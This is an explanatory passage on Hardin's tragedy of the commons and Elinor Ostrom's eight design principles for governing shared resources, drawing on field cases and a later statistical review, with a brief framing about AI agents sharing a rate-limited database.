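# Ostrom's design principles for shared resources and their use with AI agents

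## Why did Hardin expect every shared resource to be ruined?

A common-pool resource is one from which it is hard to exclude users and where what one user takes is no longer available to others. Examples include fisheries, forests, pastures and groundwater basins. The American biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people with free use of such a resource will ruin it. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political economist, disagreed. She studied communities that had kept shared resources productive for generations under their own rules, and drew eight "design principles" from them. She won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009.

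The same problem now arises among AI agents, which use language models to plan, act through tools and react to the results. Thousands of agents working for different people may query the same public database, whose server can answer only so many queries a minute. If every agent sends as many as its own task can use, the server slows down for all of them.

### Resources and the rules over them

Economists long worked with two kinds of goods. Bread is a private good because a shop can refuse it to someone who does not pay, and a loaf that one person eats is gone. National defence is a public good because a country cannot exclude any resident from it, and one resident's safety takes nothing from another's. In 1965 James Buchanan added club goods, which can be closed to outsiders and which one more member can use while taking little from the others. In 1977 Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent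 added the fourth combination, goods that are hard to close to outsiders and that leave less for others when one person uses them, as she recounted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). The Ostroms also treated both properties as matters of degree.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to exclude users** | Common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, lakes | Public goods: national defence, knowledge, weather forecasts |
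| **Easy to exclude users** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Club goods: theatres, private clubs, day-care centres |

Whether people can be kept out of a shared resource depends largely on cost. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of open range, where keeping out other people's cattle was very expensive before barbed wire. It also counts places where people put things as shared resources. A river, for example, can absorb only so much waste, and one factory's discharge uses up part of that capacity.

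A shared resource has a stock, such as the fish in a lake, and a flow, such as the fish that users land each season. A landed fish is a private good that is easy to guard and sell, and Dietz and colleagues point out the irony that a good market for fish is a major reason people catch too many. The sustainable yield is the most that users can take in each period without shrinking the stock. Some stocks hardly need time to recover. Radio bandwidth is free again as soon as people stop transmitting, so heavy use congests it without destroying it, and the database server is more like bandwidth than like a fishery.

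Who may fish depends on the property regime. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990), a review that reused Hardin's title, distinguishes four regimes. Under open access, anyone may use the resource and no rule limits its use. Under private property, an owner may keep others out. Under community property, an identifiable group excludes outsiders and regulates its own members. Under state property, the government decides who may use the resource.

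A legal property regime does little to protect a resource without an institution, meaning a set of rules in use and the people or agents who make, monitor and enforce them. Nepal's government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised the country's forests in 1957. Many of those forests had belonged to villages. Villagers who no longer controlled the nearby woods often took what they could, and deforestation sped up. The forests were now legally state property, but access to them was close to open. In 1976 the government began experimenting with handing rights back.

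### The herdsman's sum

Hardin took his central example, a pasture open to all, from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. He wrote that such an arrangement may work for centuries because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle below what the land can carry. The trouble starts when society becomes stable and each herdsman considers what he would gain from adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The animal would also add to the overgrazing, but everyone who uses the pasture shares that damage, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore gains by adding the animal, and the same reasoning applies to the next animal and to every other herdsman. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. By "tragedy" he meant the remorseless working of things. The herdsmen need not be wicked or stupid,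 and one who foresees the ruin cannot prevent it by limiting his own herd.

Gordon and Schaefer had reached a similar result for fisheries in the 1950s, though Hardin did not mention them. In their model, more fishing effort raises the catch up to a maximum sustainable yield and lowers it after that, because too few fish remain to replace the ones caught. Where no rule limits access, the fleet goes past the maximum because each fisher ignores the costs that his effort adds for everyone else. The fleet's total profit peaks at a lower effort than the catch does, so fishers under open access work harder and earn less than they could.

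For food and land, Hardin's remedy was private property or something formally like it, because an owner who overgrazes his own field bears the whole loss. Nobody can readily fence air or flowing water, so for those he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper for a polluter to treat waste than to dump it. He summed up his approach as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", and his examples included parking meters and taxes. Nobody enjoys taxes, he wrote, but people accept compulsory ones because voluntary ones would favour people without a conscience. He had no faith in appeals to conscience for the same reason, because those who respond lose out to those who ignore them. He admitted that private property combined with inheritance is unjust, but he preferred that injustice to ruin.

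Ownership does not always protect a resource from ruin. Feeny and colleagues cite a 1973 calculation about the Antarctic blue whale, which can sustain a harvest of perhaps 5 per cent a year at most. Even an owner with a perfectly secure title would make more money by killing all the whales and investing the proceeds elsewhere if they discount the future at more than 5 per cent a year.

Hardin used cattle only as an illustration. His essay was mainly about human population, and its subtitle includes the claim that "the population problem has no technical solution". He thought that a welfare state turns child-rearing into a commons, since parents decide how many children to have and society shares the cost. He rejected a United Nations declaration that left family size to the family, and he wanted people to give up the freedom to breed. Economists mostly kept the pasture example and ignored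 the rest of the essay. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, found that few economists engaged with the essay in its first decade, and that its call for compulsory population control largely dropped out of discussion as the phrase "tragedy of the commons" spread.

### A lake with five users

Hardin gave no numbers beyond his +1 and −1, but a small lake can serve as a numerical example. It holds 100 tons of fish, which is its limit, and five users fish it in rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each user takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100 before the next round. The sustainable yield is therefore 50 tons per round.

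If the five users take 12 tons each, they remove 60 tons and leave 40, which grow to 80. They then take another 60 and leave 20, which grow to 40. In the third round they want 60 tons but only 40 remain, so they empty the lake. One greedy user would also empty it, but more slowly.

| Tons in the lake at the start of round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five take 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
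| One takes 12, four take 10 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 72 | 40 | 0 |
| All five take 12 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The herdsman's reasoning applies here too. Suppose everyone takes 10 tons and one user considers taking an eleventh, which he would keep for himself. That leaves 49 tons in the water, which grow to 98, so the five must together take 48 tons instead of 50 in the next round to bring the lake back to 100. If they split that cut equally, he gives up 0.4 tons after gaining 1, while the group as a whole gains 1 ton and loses 2. With a hundred users sharing the cut, he would give up only 0.02 tons, so the temptation grows with the number of users. If nobody cuts back, the single extra ton empties the lake in the seventh round, because the shortfall doubles every round until the users want 50 tons and only 36 are left.

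Real fish stocks are less regular than this. Gordon doubted that large broods depend on large numbers of spawning adults, and a community that does not know its sustainable yield has a harder task than the five users do. The lake example still shows, as Hardin saw, that the harm in an act depends on the state of the whole system at the time. A catch of 12 tons is harmless if the other four users take 9 each, which is a problem for any rule that judges each catch by itself.

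### What the argument takes for granted

The lake example fixes the number of users at five. Under true open access, a sixth would arrive as soon as the fishing was good and could take whatever the five had saved. Feeny and colleagues trace much of the confusion in this literature to treating common property as open access. Medieval English commons, which Hardin's pasture calls to mind, usually had rules. Many villages practised stinting, limiting the number of animals each owner could graze.

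Hardin's herdsmen also never speak to one another. Frischmann and colleagues object that he ruled out communication and cooperation by assumption. Five users who talked could at least work out that the limit is 50 tons and that taking 10 each would stay within it. Without monitoring, however, nobody could see what the others caught, so a promise to stop at 10 tons would be hard to trust, and a user who suspected the others of cheating would have little reason to keep his own promise.

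Hardin's herdsmen also lack the power to change the rules. Feeny and colleagues think that real herdsmen would probably meet after a few years of declining yields, close the pasture to outsiders and agree on limits. This is plausible, but it takes work. Rules are themselves a public good, as Dietz and colleagues note. A user who skips the meetings and patrols enjoys a healthy lake as much as the users who took part. Anyone who hopes that users will govern themselves has to explain who will do this work.

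The last missing condition is a shared future. Over three rounds, a user in the overfished lake catches 12, 12 and 8 tons, a total of 32, while a user in the well-kept lake catches 30. Someone who plans to leave after the third round comes out 2 tons ahead in the overfished lake, but someone who stays is 8 tons behind after the fourth and falls another 10 behind with each later round. Villagers whose families have grazed the same land for generations, and who expect their grandchildren to do so, are in the position of the user who stays.

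Where these conditions do hold, Hardin's prediction is largely accurate. Feeny and colleagues accept that open access led to the depletion of whales in the open ocean, the extinction of the passenger pigeon and the near-extinction of the bison.

### Prisoners and herders

Scholars have often modeled Hardin's pasture as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the police hold two suspects. If both keep silent, both get light sentences, and if both inform, both get long ones. If only one informs, he goes free or gets an even lighter sentence, while the other gets the longest sentence. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by informing, so both inform and end up worse off than if they had kept silent.

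Ostrom (1990) gave a numerical example of the herders' dilemma in *Reflections on the Commons*, a chapter of her best-known book. Two herders share a meadow that can feed L animals for a season. If each grazes L/2 animals, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they like, both earn nothing. If only one does so, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing whatever the other does, since he earns 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the other doesn't. Two sensible herders will both overgraze and earn nothing, when they could have earned 20 units between them.

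Ostrom objected that policy advice treats the users of natural resources as if they were as stuck as the prisoners, who cannot change the district attorney's offer, when many of them can change the rules they live under. In her example, a fine of 2 units on anyone who exceeds L/2 would be enough to make restraint the better choice, provided the herders agreed to the fine and could collect it. Overgrazing would then pay 9 against a restrained neighbour and −2 against an unrestrained one, less than restraint pays in either case. Cole and Grossman, in *Institutions Matter! Why the Herder Problem is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, go further and argue that the two games differ in kind, because herders do not face the barriers to communication that make defection the dominant choice for prisoners. They accept that herders who can talk may still fail to agree.

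Some theorists therefore prefer an assurance game, in which each user holds back if the others do. Ostrom's game becomes one if the payoff of 11 drops to 9, perhaps because the neighbours shun a herder who overgrazes alone. Each herder then does best by doing what the other does, so either restraint or overgrazing can last, depending on what each expects of the other. According to Dietz and colleagues, Hardin's prediction holds when people play once and cannot communicate, but not necessarily when play continues with no fixed end.

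### The missing adjective

Hardin later accepted part of the criticism. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that, judging by his critics, the most serious mistake in his original essay was omitting the word "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. *Uncommon Tragedy*, a socialist critique of his theory, dates the same concession to a 1988 letter or reply in the magazine *New Scientist*.

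Hardin's correction limits his claim to shared resources under open access, where it is hard to dispute. But he conceded less than it seems, because he still saw a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, either of which might work or fail. A village that jointly owns its pasture and polices it without officials is neither, and the same is true of many cases Ostrom studied. Hardin's phrase "mutual coercion" would seem to describe such a village well, but Feeny and colleagues read him as meaning the institutions of a representative state.

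## What did communities that kept their shared resources have in common?

Ostrom based her answer on fieldwork by anthropologists, sociologists, historians and engineers who had spent years in villages that shared fisheries, forests, pastures and canals. Almost nobody had compared their findings, because they published in scattered places and mostly cited their own disciplines. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) writes that she discovered this literature in 1985, when she joined a panel on common property at the US National Academy of Sciences. Her colleagues at Indiana University soon listed nearly 1,000 cases, and by 1989 the list had almost 5,000.

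Most of these studies were of little use for comparison. Ostrom's team wanted cases that were based on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the 2010 journal version of Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports that the team screened more than 500 studies and spent over two years on a manual for coding them. The team ended up with 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

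Edella Schlager analysed the fishers and found that 33 of the groups had informal rules about who could fish where and how, while 11 had no organisation at all. No government managed any of them. Shui Yan Tang analysed the irrigation systems and found that 18 of the 25 run by farmers (72 per cent) performed well. The 12 run by government agencies did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the lecture gives their successes as both seven, which is 58 per cent, and 40 per cent, which is about five. The farmers did better on either figure, though with so few systems the difference could be chance. In a later comparison of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those run by farmers also did better.

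### No winning rule

Ostrom had planned to use statistics to find which rules were associated with success. She gave up during a sabbatical in Germany in 1988, because there were too many rules and none of them worked everywhere. The coded cases contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 kinds about where, when, how and on what basis users could harvest.

The lasting systems differed widely in how they assigned rights to the resource. In Japanese mountain villages, the right to use the common land belonged to the household, so a large family had no advantage over a small one. In the Swiss village of Törbel, it passed to individual male citizens. Around Valencia, in eastern Spain, a farmer's right to water came with his land, and in the northern Philippines it came with a share in an irrigation association. Ostrom concluded that these differences helped explain why the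 systems lasted, since each set of rules suited its own place.

She therefore looked for broader features that long-lasting institutions shared and failed ones lacked. She called them design principles, which misled some readers because the villagers had no such principles in mind when they made their rules. Ostrom later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name. The principles also rest on fewer cases than readers might assume from the 500 studies, because she drew them from the long-lasting institutions described in her book while her team was still coding the larger set. In 1990 she called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

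Some of the institutions she called "long-lasting" were very old. Törbel has written records of land tenure from 1224, and 84 farmers on two of Valencia's canals met in 1435 to approve regulations that built on older customs. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary from the Ostrom Workshop, her research centre at Indiana University, gives two tests of a robust institution: whether it makes the resource more sustainable, and whether successive generations keep to its rules.

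### Three levels of rules

Rules have to change to last for centuries, so a community also needs rules for changing them. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use. They set when, where and how users may take from the resource, who monitors them and the penalties for violations. Collective-choice rules govern how users or officials make and change the operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions and how people make the collective-choice rules.

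Törbel had rules at all three levels. At the operational level, a regulation of 1517 said that no citizen could send more cows to the alp, the high summer pasture, than he could feed over the winter. At the collective-choice level, all citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to discuss policy and elect officials. At the constitutional level, articles signed in 1483 determined who would have a vote by letting the existing inhabitants decide whether an outsider could join the community.

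The deeper rules are usually harder to change, and they affect how fast the other rules can change. When labour became expensive in the Swiss Alps, villages that required unanimity adapted their common-property institutions more slowly than villages that did not. Users who have no say above the operational level cannot change the rules they act under, just as the two prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma cannot.

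### The principles and their mechanisms

The 2010 version of the list splits each of three original principles in two. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás proposed the change after reviewing about 100 studies, partly because the original wording mixed up social and ecological conditions. The list Ostrom adopted follows, slightly shortened.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
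| 1A. User boundaries | Clear, locally understood boundaries separate legitimate users from everyone else |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | Clear boundaries separate the resource from the larger system around it |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | Rules for taking and for upkeep suit local social and environmental conditions |
| 2B. Taking and contributing | Rules for taking match rules for upkeep, so that costs are proportional to benefits |
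| 3. Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect may help to make and change them |
| 4A. Monitoring users | Users, or people accountable to them, check what users take and contribute |
| 4B. Monitoring the resource | Users, or people accountable to them, check the resource's condition |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start very low and grow if a user keeps breaking a rule |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes with each other or with officials quickly, cheaply and locally |
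| 7. Recognition of rights | The government recognises local users' right to make their own rules |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Where a resource is closely tied to a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it |

**Boundaries.** A boundary around the users keeps newcomers from taking what the others have saved. In Törbel, an outsider could buy a field, but this did not make him a member with the right to graze the alp or cut timber. A closed boundary is not enough, however, because the users can still deplete the resource themselves, as the five users of the lake did.

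Users also need to know what they are managing. Companies and towns that pumped groundwater from under Los Angeles could see the level falling in their own wells, but nobody knew where the basins ended, how much everyone took or how far seawater had come in. Pumpers in three of the basins formed associations, shared the cost of technical studies and then negotiated limits that a court could enforce. In the nearby Mojave Desert, a water agency went to court in 1966 as if the whole region were one basin, though it had 15, some of them unconnected. Pumpers disagreed about which areas were short of water, and the state had reported that two of the larger basins were not. The case stopped in 1974, and nobody had limited pumping by the time Ostrom wrote.

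**Their rules fit local conditions.** A rule from somewhere else may permit too much use or be impossible to apply. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the wintering rule let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter on stored hay, which was scarce because the land was steep and dry. The rule was also easy to check, because the herdsmen took all the cows up together and the village already had to count them to divide the summer's cheese. An official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half the fine. The number of cows the hay can feed may not match the number the pasture can support, but observers have seldom reported overgrazing on Swiss alpine pastures.

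The Spanish irrigators fitted their rules to the supply of water. In Valencia, farmers along a canal irrigated in a fixed order, and each took what he needed as long as he wasted none. Water was scarcer in Murcia and Orihuela, so each farmer there could irrigate only for a fixed time. Alicante had a dam, built in 1594, and its irrigators could check how much water was stored before they bought hours of it at auction. An auction would have made less sense in Valencia, which had no large reservoir until 1951, because a buyer could not have known how much water an hour would bring.

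**Taking and contributing.** Shared works fall apart if some people maintain them and others get the benefit. The *zanjeras*, irrigation associations in the northern Philippines, handled this through shares. Each share came with a vote and a plot of land, and its holder had to supply a set amount of labour and materials. Nine zanjeras together maintained a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock that the river destroyed every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. Members worked about 39 days a year without pay and missed only about two of the days they owed.

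The three zanjeras that supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials received 55 per cent of the water. The next three supplied 30 per cent and received 25, and the last three supplied 22 and received 20. Sending more water downstream could have raised the total harvest, but the downstream groups would then have owed more work, which they might not have been able to supply. When a researcher asked members about their main problems, none complained that the division of water was unfair.

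**Collective choice.** People who make rules from a distance often know too little to make good ones. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers competed for the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative spent more than a decade working out a better system. They listed every usable site, spaced so that a net at one would not stop fish from reaching the next. Each September the fishers drew lots for a starting site. Every day until January each boat moved one site east, and from then until May it moved one site west, so everyone had the same chance at the migrating fish.

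A government official would have had to fish there for a long time to make that map. People who live under a rule also find out quickly if nobody can enforce it, and can change it if they have the authority. Alanya's rotation was ingenious, but the fishery had no regular forum for changing the rules and no limit on the number of fishers, and Ostrom rated it as fragile.

### Watching and punishing

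Theorists doubted that users would monitor one another, for the same reason that users might not bother to make rules. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that a person who punishes a cheat bears the burden himself, while everyone shares the benefit.

In Alanya, the rotation meant that monitoring took almost no extra effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would be there early in the morning, so anyone who tried to steal it ran into the person with most reason to object. The other fishers backed him because they wanted the same protection on their own good days. They dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse. Irrigation turns work similarly. The farmer whose turn is ending would like more time, and the next farmer, waiting at his gate, would like to start early, so each holds the other to the schedule without spending extra time on monitoring.

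Other resources needed guards. A Japanese mountainside was too big for villagers to watch while they worked, and it was closed for most of the year. Many villages hired "detectives" who patrolled daily on horseback, in pairs. The detectives could demand money and sake from people they caught, which gave them a reason to keep looking. Valencia's farmers paid ditch-riders to patrol the canals and could see whether the riders were doing their work. Guards who answer to the users can lose their jobs if they are lazy or take sides.

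Somebody has to monitor the resource as well as its users, because if the limit is wrong, everyone could obey it while the resource declined. In Törbel the village forester marked the trees that were ready for cutting. Teams from the households felled them and stacked the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decided who got which pile. Nobody was allowed to cut timber at any other time, so a villager with an axe in the forest out of season was plainly breaking the rules.

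The Japanese villages also had penalties that ranged from mild to severe. An occasional offender might settle the matter by giving the detective a bottle of sake. Offenders also lost what they had cut and had to pay the village to get their tools and horses back. In the worst cases, the village could shun or banish a family.

Officials could adjust the penalty to the reason for the offence. A detective in the village of Hirano found 30 people in the closed commons, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables because they thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village had them pay their fines as donations to the school.

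### Why a small fine can be enough

The surviving books of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district organised much like Valencia, list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 1,000 farmers each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 such thefts, a rate of 0.8 per cent. The guards surely missed some, but even if they missed three thefts in four, the rate would be only 3.2 per cent. Theft was this rare even though the usual fine was a few pennies at most, much less than the rules allowed.

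A few pennies could hardly outweigh the value of water in a dry month. The simplest account of the choice, which Ostrom gives, compares the return from complying with the return from breaking the rule minus the penalty. Adding the chance of detection and the value of the future gives a fuller condition. A user complies when

G < p × F + V

where G is the gain from the breach, p is the chance of detection, F is the fine and V is the value of the continued cooperation that the breach puts at risk.

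Suppose the five users of the lake have agreed to take 10 tons each per round, and one of them thinks about taking 12. He would gain 2 tons. The others detect half of all cheating and fine a cheat 1 ton, so his expected fine is only 0.5 tons. But he also plans to fish for ten more rounds. He will catch 100 tons in that time if the agreement lasts, but only about 32 if it collapses and everyone takes 12 until the lake is empty. If his cheating raises the chance of collapse by one in 40, his expected loss from that is a fortieth of the 68-ton difference, or 1.7 tons. Including the fine, his total expected loss is 2.2 tons, slightly more than he would gain, so he keeps to his 10.

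| The user's situation | Gain from cheating (tons) | Cooperation at risk (tons) | Fine needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement looks solid | 2 | 1.7 | Over 0.6 tons |
| He expects it to collapse whatever he does | 2 | 0 | Over 4 tons |
| It looks solid, but his family is hungry and the extra 2 tons are worth 10 to him | 10 | 1.7 | Over 16.6 tons |

When the agreement seems likely to last, the prospect of losing its future benefits provides most of the deterrent, and the fine only has to outweigh the small gain from cheating that remains. No reasonable fine would deter the hungry family, because it would have to be 16.6 tons, more than a whole round's catch. Ostrom thought that heavy penalties do harm in such cases, because a person who normally obeys but breaks a rule once in desperation will resent them and may stop cooperating. A small fine stops the breach, reminds him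 of the rule, and shows him that other cheats are likely to be caught, which gives him a reason to keep complying. If he keeps offending, the others have grounds to raise the penalty.

A user who expects a collapse no longer has any cooperation to protect, so a fine that was large enough to deter them last year is now far too small. Compliance therefore depends heavily on seeing others comply. Ostrom called this "quasi-voluntary compliance", a term she took from Margaret Levi, who had studied taxpayers. Most people pay their taxes without being forced, partly because they know the state will force those who don't. A villager likewise keeps the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most others do, because nobody wants to be the only one making sacrifices.

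It also partly answers Elster. A farmer who checks on his neighbours and finds no violation learns that it is safe to keep complying himself. He alone gets that benefit, whatever the group gains from his vigilance. But the benefit does not explain why he would confront a cheat. The Alanya fisher did so to defend his own site, and the guards did so to collect fines and sake and to keep their jobs.

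Game theorists had proposed a harsher solution, the "grim trigger", in which everyone cooperates until one person cheats, and then nobody cooperates again. In theory the threat is so severe that nobody cheats. Ostrom found no coded case in which users did this. In Castellón, where guards and farmers reported more than one offence a day, it would have ended the irrigation system within a day or two. At the other extreme, a Japanese village's commons survived the depression of the 1930s even though nearly everyone took wood illegally at night and nearly everyone knew it. The villagers stole only what they badly needed, and the inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy because they expected the hardship to pass.

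### Courts, governments and layers

**Conflict resolution.** People can disagree about what even a simple rule means, and somebody has to settle the question before they stop cooperating. Suppose every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canal. Ostrom asks whether a child under ten counts as a person and whether four hours count as a day. If some families get away with sending their weakest members, the others will feel foolish for sending their strongest, and soon only children and old people will turn up.

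In Valencia, a water court met every Thursday morning outside the Apostles' Door of the cathedral. The elected heads of seven canals sat as judges, but the head of the canal in dispute stood aside. The judges questioned the parties in front of onlookers, with no lawyers, and decided at once. A farmer who thought a guard had cheated him could bring his complaint within the week, while his crop could still be saved. The public hearings also let everyone else see that the rules were being applied.

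**Recognition of rights.** A local rule is weak if anyone who dislikes it can get the government to overturn it. Alanya's fishers enforced their own rules and needed little from the state. National law gave cooperatives some authority over "local arrangements", and each year the fishers deposited their signed list of fishing sites with the mayor and the police.

Canada's federal officials did not recognize the rules that the fishers of Port Lameron, in Nova Scotia, had made for their own waters. The fishers had divided these waters among different kinds of gear and kept outsiders away by warning them over the radio and threatening to cut their lines. The officials treated the whole east coast as open access and began to license fishing themselves. They froze the number of licences for herring nets without notice, and men who had only ever caught herring for bait faced losing their nets. The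 officials relented after protests.

Many people along the coast took out licences they did not need, in case the government later stopped issuing them. In Newfoundland the number of registered fishers rose from 15,351 in 1974 to 35,080 in 1980, though by one estimate 11,197 people actually fished. The government's attempt to control access had given thousands more people a claim to the fish. Nepal's villagers had responded similarly when the state took over their forests.

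**Nested enterprises.** Farmers who share a side canal well can still run out of water if users upstream take it all. They need an arrangement for the main canal too, but a single organisation for thousands of farmers is hard to set up, and most of its members will never meet. It is easier to organise neighbours first and then join the groups together.

At Gal Oya, a large irrigation scheme in Sri Lanka, earlier efforts to organise the farmers had failed. A later team started with small groups of neighbours who solved minor problems together. Formal organisations of farmers on the same field canal came only after that, and the system eventually had four layers. Spain's irrigation districts had three or four. The trust that neighbours build by solving small problems can thus support agreements across a much larger system. Ostrom still rated Gal Oya as fragile, because the farmers' rights depended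 on the goodwill of the irrigation department.

### A beach with too many nets

The fishing village of Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, had excellent rules for taking turns but still overused its fishery. Its fishers worked from the beach with half-mile-long nets that each cost about three times a household's yearly income. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, and the best catches came at dawn, so the owners launched their nets in a fixed sequence that gave each net a turn at the best times and places. The anthropologist Paul Alexander spent two years there and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although the village was violent in other respects.

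The sequence developed when there were about 20 nets. It shared out the fish fairly but did not limit the number of nets. A 1933 national law froze the number at those already in use, 32 in Mawelle, but officials did not enforce it. A new road and an ice factory then opened up the market for fresh fish. Prices quadrupled between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets.

The fishers understood the problem and repeatedly petitioned the government to enforce a limit on the number of nets. The government agreed to one in 1946, and the growth slowed. In the 1960s, two local faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more nets. One family among the existing owners had shares in both net 1 and net 84, the last of the old nets. When net 84's turn came, the family launched net 1 instead, which restarted the sequence and shut out the newcomers. When the owners tried this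 again in 1966, a brawl broke out at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turn. By 1971 there were about 100 nets, where 20 or 30 would have been enough, and the average net was used seven times a year.

Ostrom credits Mawelle with rules that fitted local conditions, monitoring and, in her summary table, graduated sanctions. But the community could not effectively limit who fished, had no authority to change its own rules and had no forum for settling the dispute, and the government did not respect its decisions. The fishers' good rules for taking turns could not make up for these gaps, because each new net left everyone with fewer turns.

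Ostrom's table has 14 entries, some of which cover several places. She rated six as robust, three as fragile and five as failures. The robust ones met every principle that applied to them, while none of the failures met more than three. The match is weak evidence for five of the six robust entries, because Ostrom drew the principles from those cases. The sixth, the Los Angeles groundwater basins, is better evidence because she did not use it to draw up the list. The failures are also better evidence, because they could have shared the same features but did not. Still, Ostrom chose and rated all 14 entries herself, and only later statistical tests could show whether the pattern held elsewhere.

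## How well do the principles predict success in the field?

In the two decades after Ostrom published her list, other researchers compared it with fisheries, forests, pastures and canals around the world. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) pulled together the results of 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. Sixty evaluated the principles explicitly, and 31 addressed the same ideas without mentioning the principles.

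The team first scored how strongly each study supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). Two people scored each study, and if they disagreed, the team kept the lower score. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". It hardly differed between forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, but it was higher for the 82 studies with field evidence (about 3.9) than for nine purely theoretical papers (2.33).

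Most of the objections were therefore theoretical. They may still be right, because a researcher looking for eight features in a village can easily miss a ninth.

### Success with and without each principle

The team also took 77 cases from the more detailed studies. A case counted as a success if its author reported good environmental management over the long term, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown. The team marked each principle as present, absent or unclear, based on the author's account. Their two monitoring principles differ from those in the later list. Principle 4A covers whether anyone monitors at all, and 4B covers whether the monitors are users or answer to them.

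A case supports a principle if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

| Principle | Supporting cases | Opposing cases | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | 53 | 10 | 79% (31 of 39) | 8% (2 of 24) |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | 29 | 13 | 71% (22 of 31) | 36% (4 of 11) |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | 25 | 5 | 80% (20 of 25) | 0% (0 of 5) |
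| 2B. Taking and contributing | 20 | 2 | 92% (11 of 12) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| 3. Collective choice | 36 | 13 | 74% (20 of 27) | 27% (6 of 22) |
| 4A. Monitors exist | 50 | 13 | 76% (32 of 42) | 14% (3 of 21) |
| 4B. Monitors answer to users | 35 | 3 | 96% (27 of 28) | 20% (2 of 10) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 25 | 11 | 65% (13 of 20) | 25% (4 of 16) |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 32 | 10 | 76% (26 of 34) | 25% (2 of 8) |
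| 7. Recognition of rights | 35 | 16 | 68% (28 of 41) | 30% (3 of 10) |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 34 | 17 | 68% (27 of 40) | 36% (4 of 11) |

Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. All were significantly associated with success at the 5 per cent level except nested enterprises, which reached only the 10 per cent level. Monitors who answer to the users had the best record. Only one of the 28 communities that had them failed, compared with ten of the 42 that had monitors of any kind.

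In Jylachitti, a forest in the hills of Nepal, the households that used the forest paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, another forest in the same hills, the local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people were beginning to take too much wood. But the municipality had also banned all harvesting in Dhulikhel, which fitted badly with local life because villagers had always collected leaf litter and fallen twigs there. Either the way the guards were paid and supervised or the ban could explain the overuse.

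No principle has an entry for all 77 cases, and the 20-to-2 record for matching contributions to benefits comes from just 22 of them. The gaps are probably not random. A researcher explaining why a fishery collapsed has more reason to mention that nobody monitored the boats than to list the principles that were in place. This selective reporting would make the principles look like better predictors of success than they are.

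The coders also followed each author's conclusions, even when they read the evidence differently themselves. This kept the coders' hopes for the principles out of the data but let in the authors' hopes, and many authors knew Ostrom's list before they judged their cases. The review could cover only places that somebody had studied, so it leaves out any village whose institution collapsed before a researcher arrived.

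The counts depend heavily on how the team coded the cases. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), an earlier draft, covered 112 studies and used each author's own measure of success. Conflict resolution had 44 supporting cases and two opposing ones in the draft, but 32 and ten in the final version a year later. For graduated sanctions, supporting cases fell from 40 to 25 and opposing cases rose from eight to 11.

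Running 11 tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by 11. Six principles still meet this stricter threshold: user boundaries, fit with local conditions, taking and contributing, collective choice and the two on monitoring.

### Which principles go together

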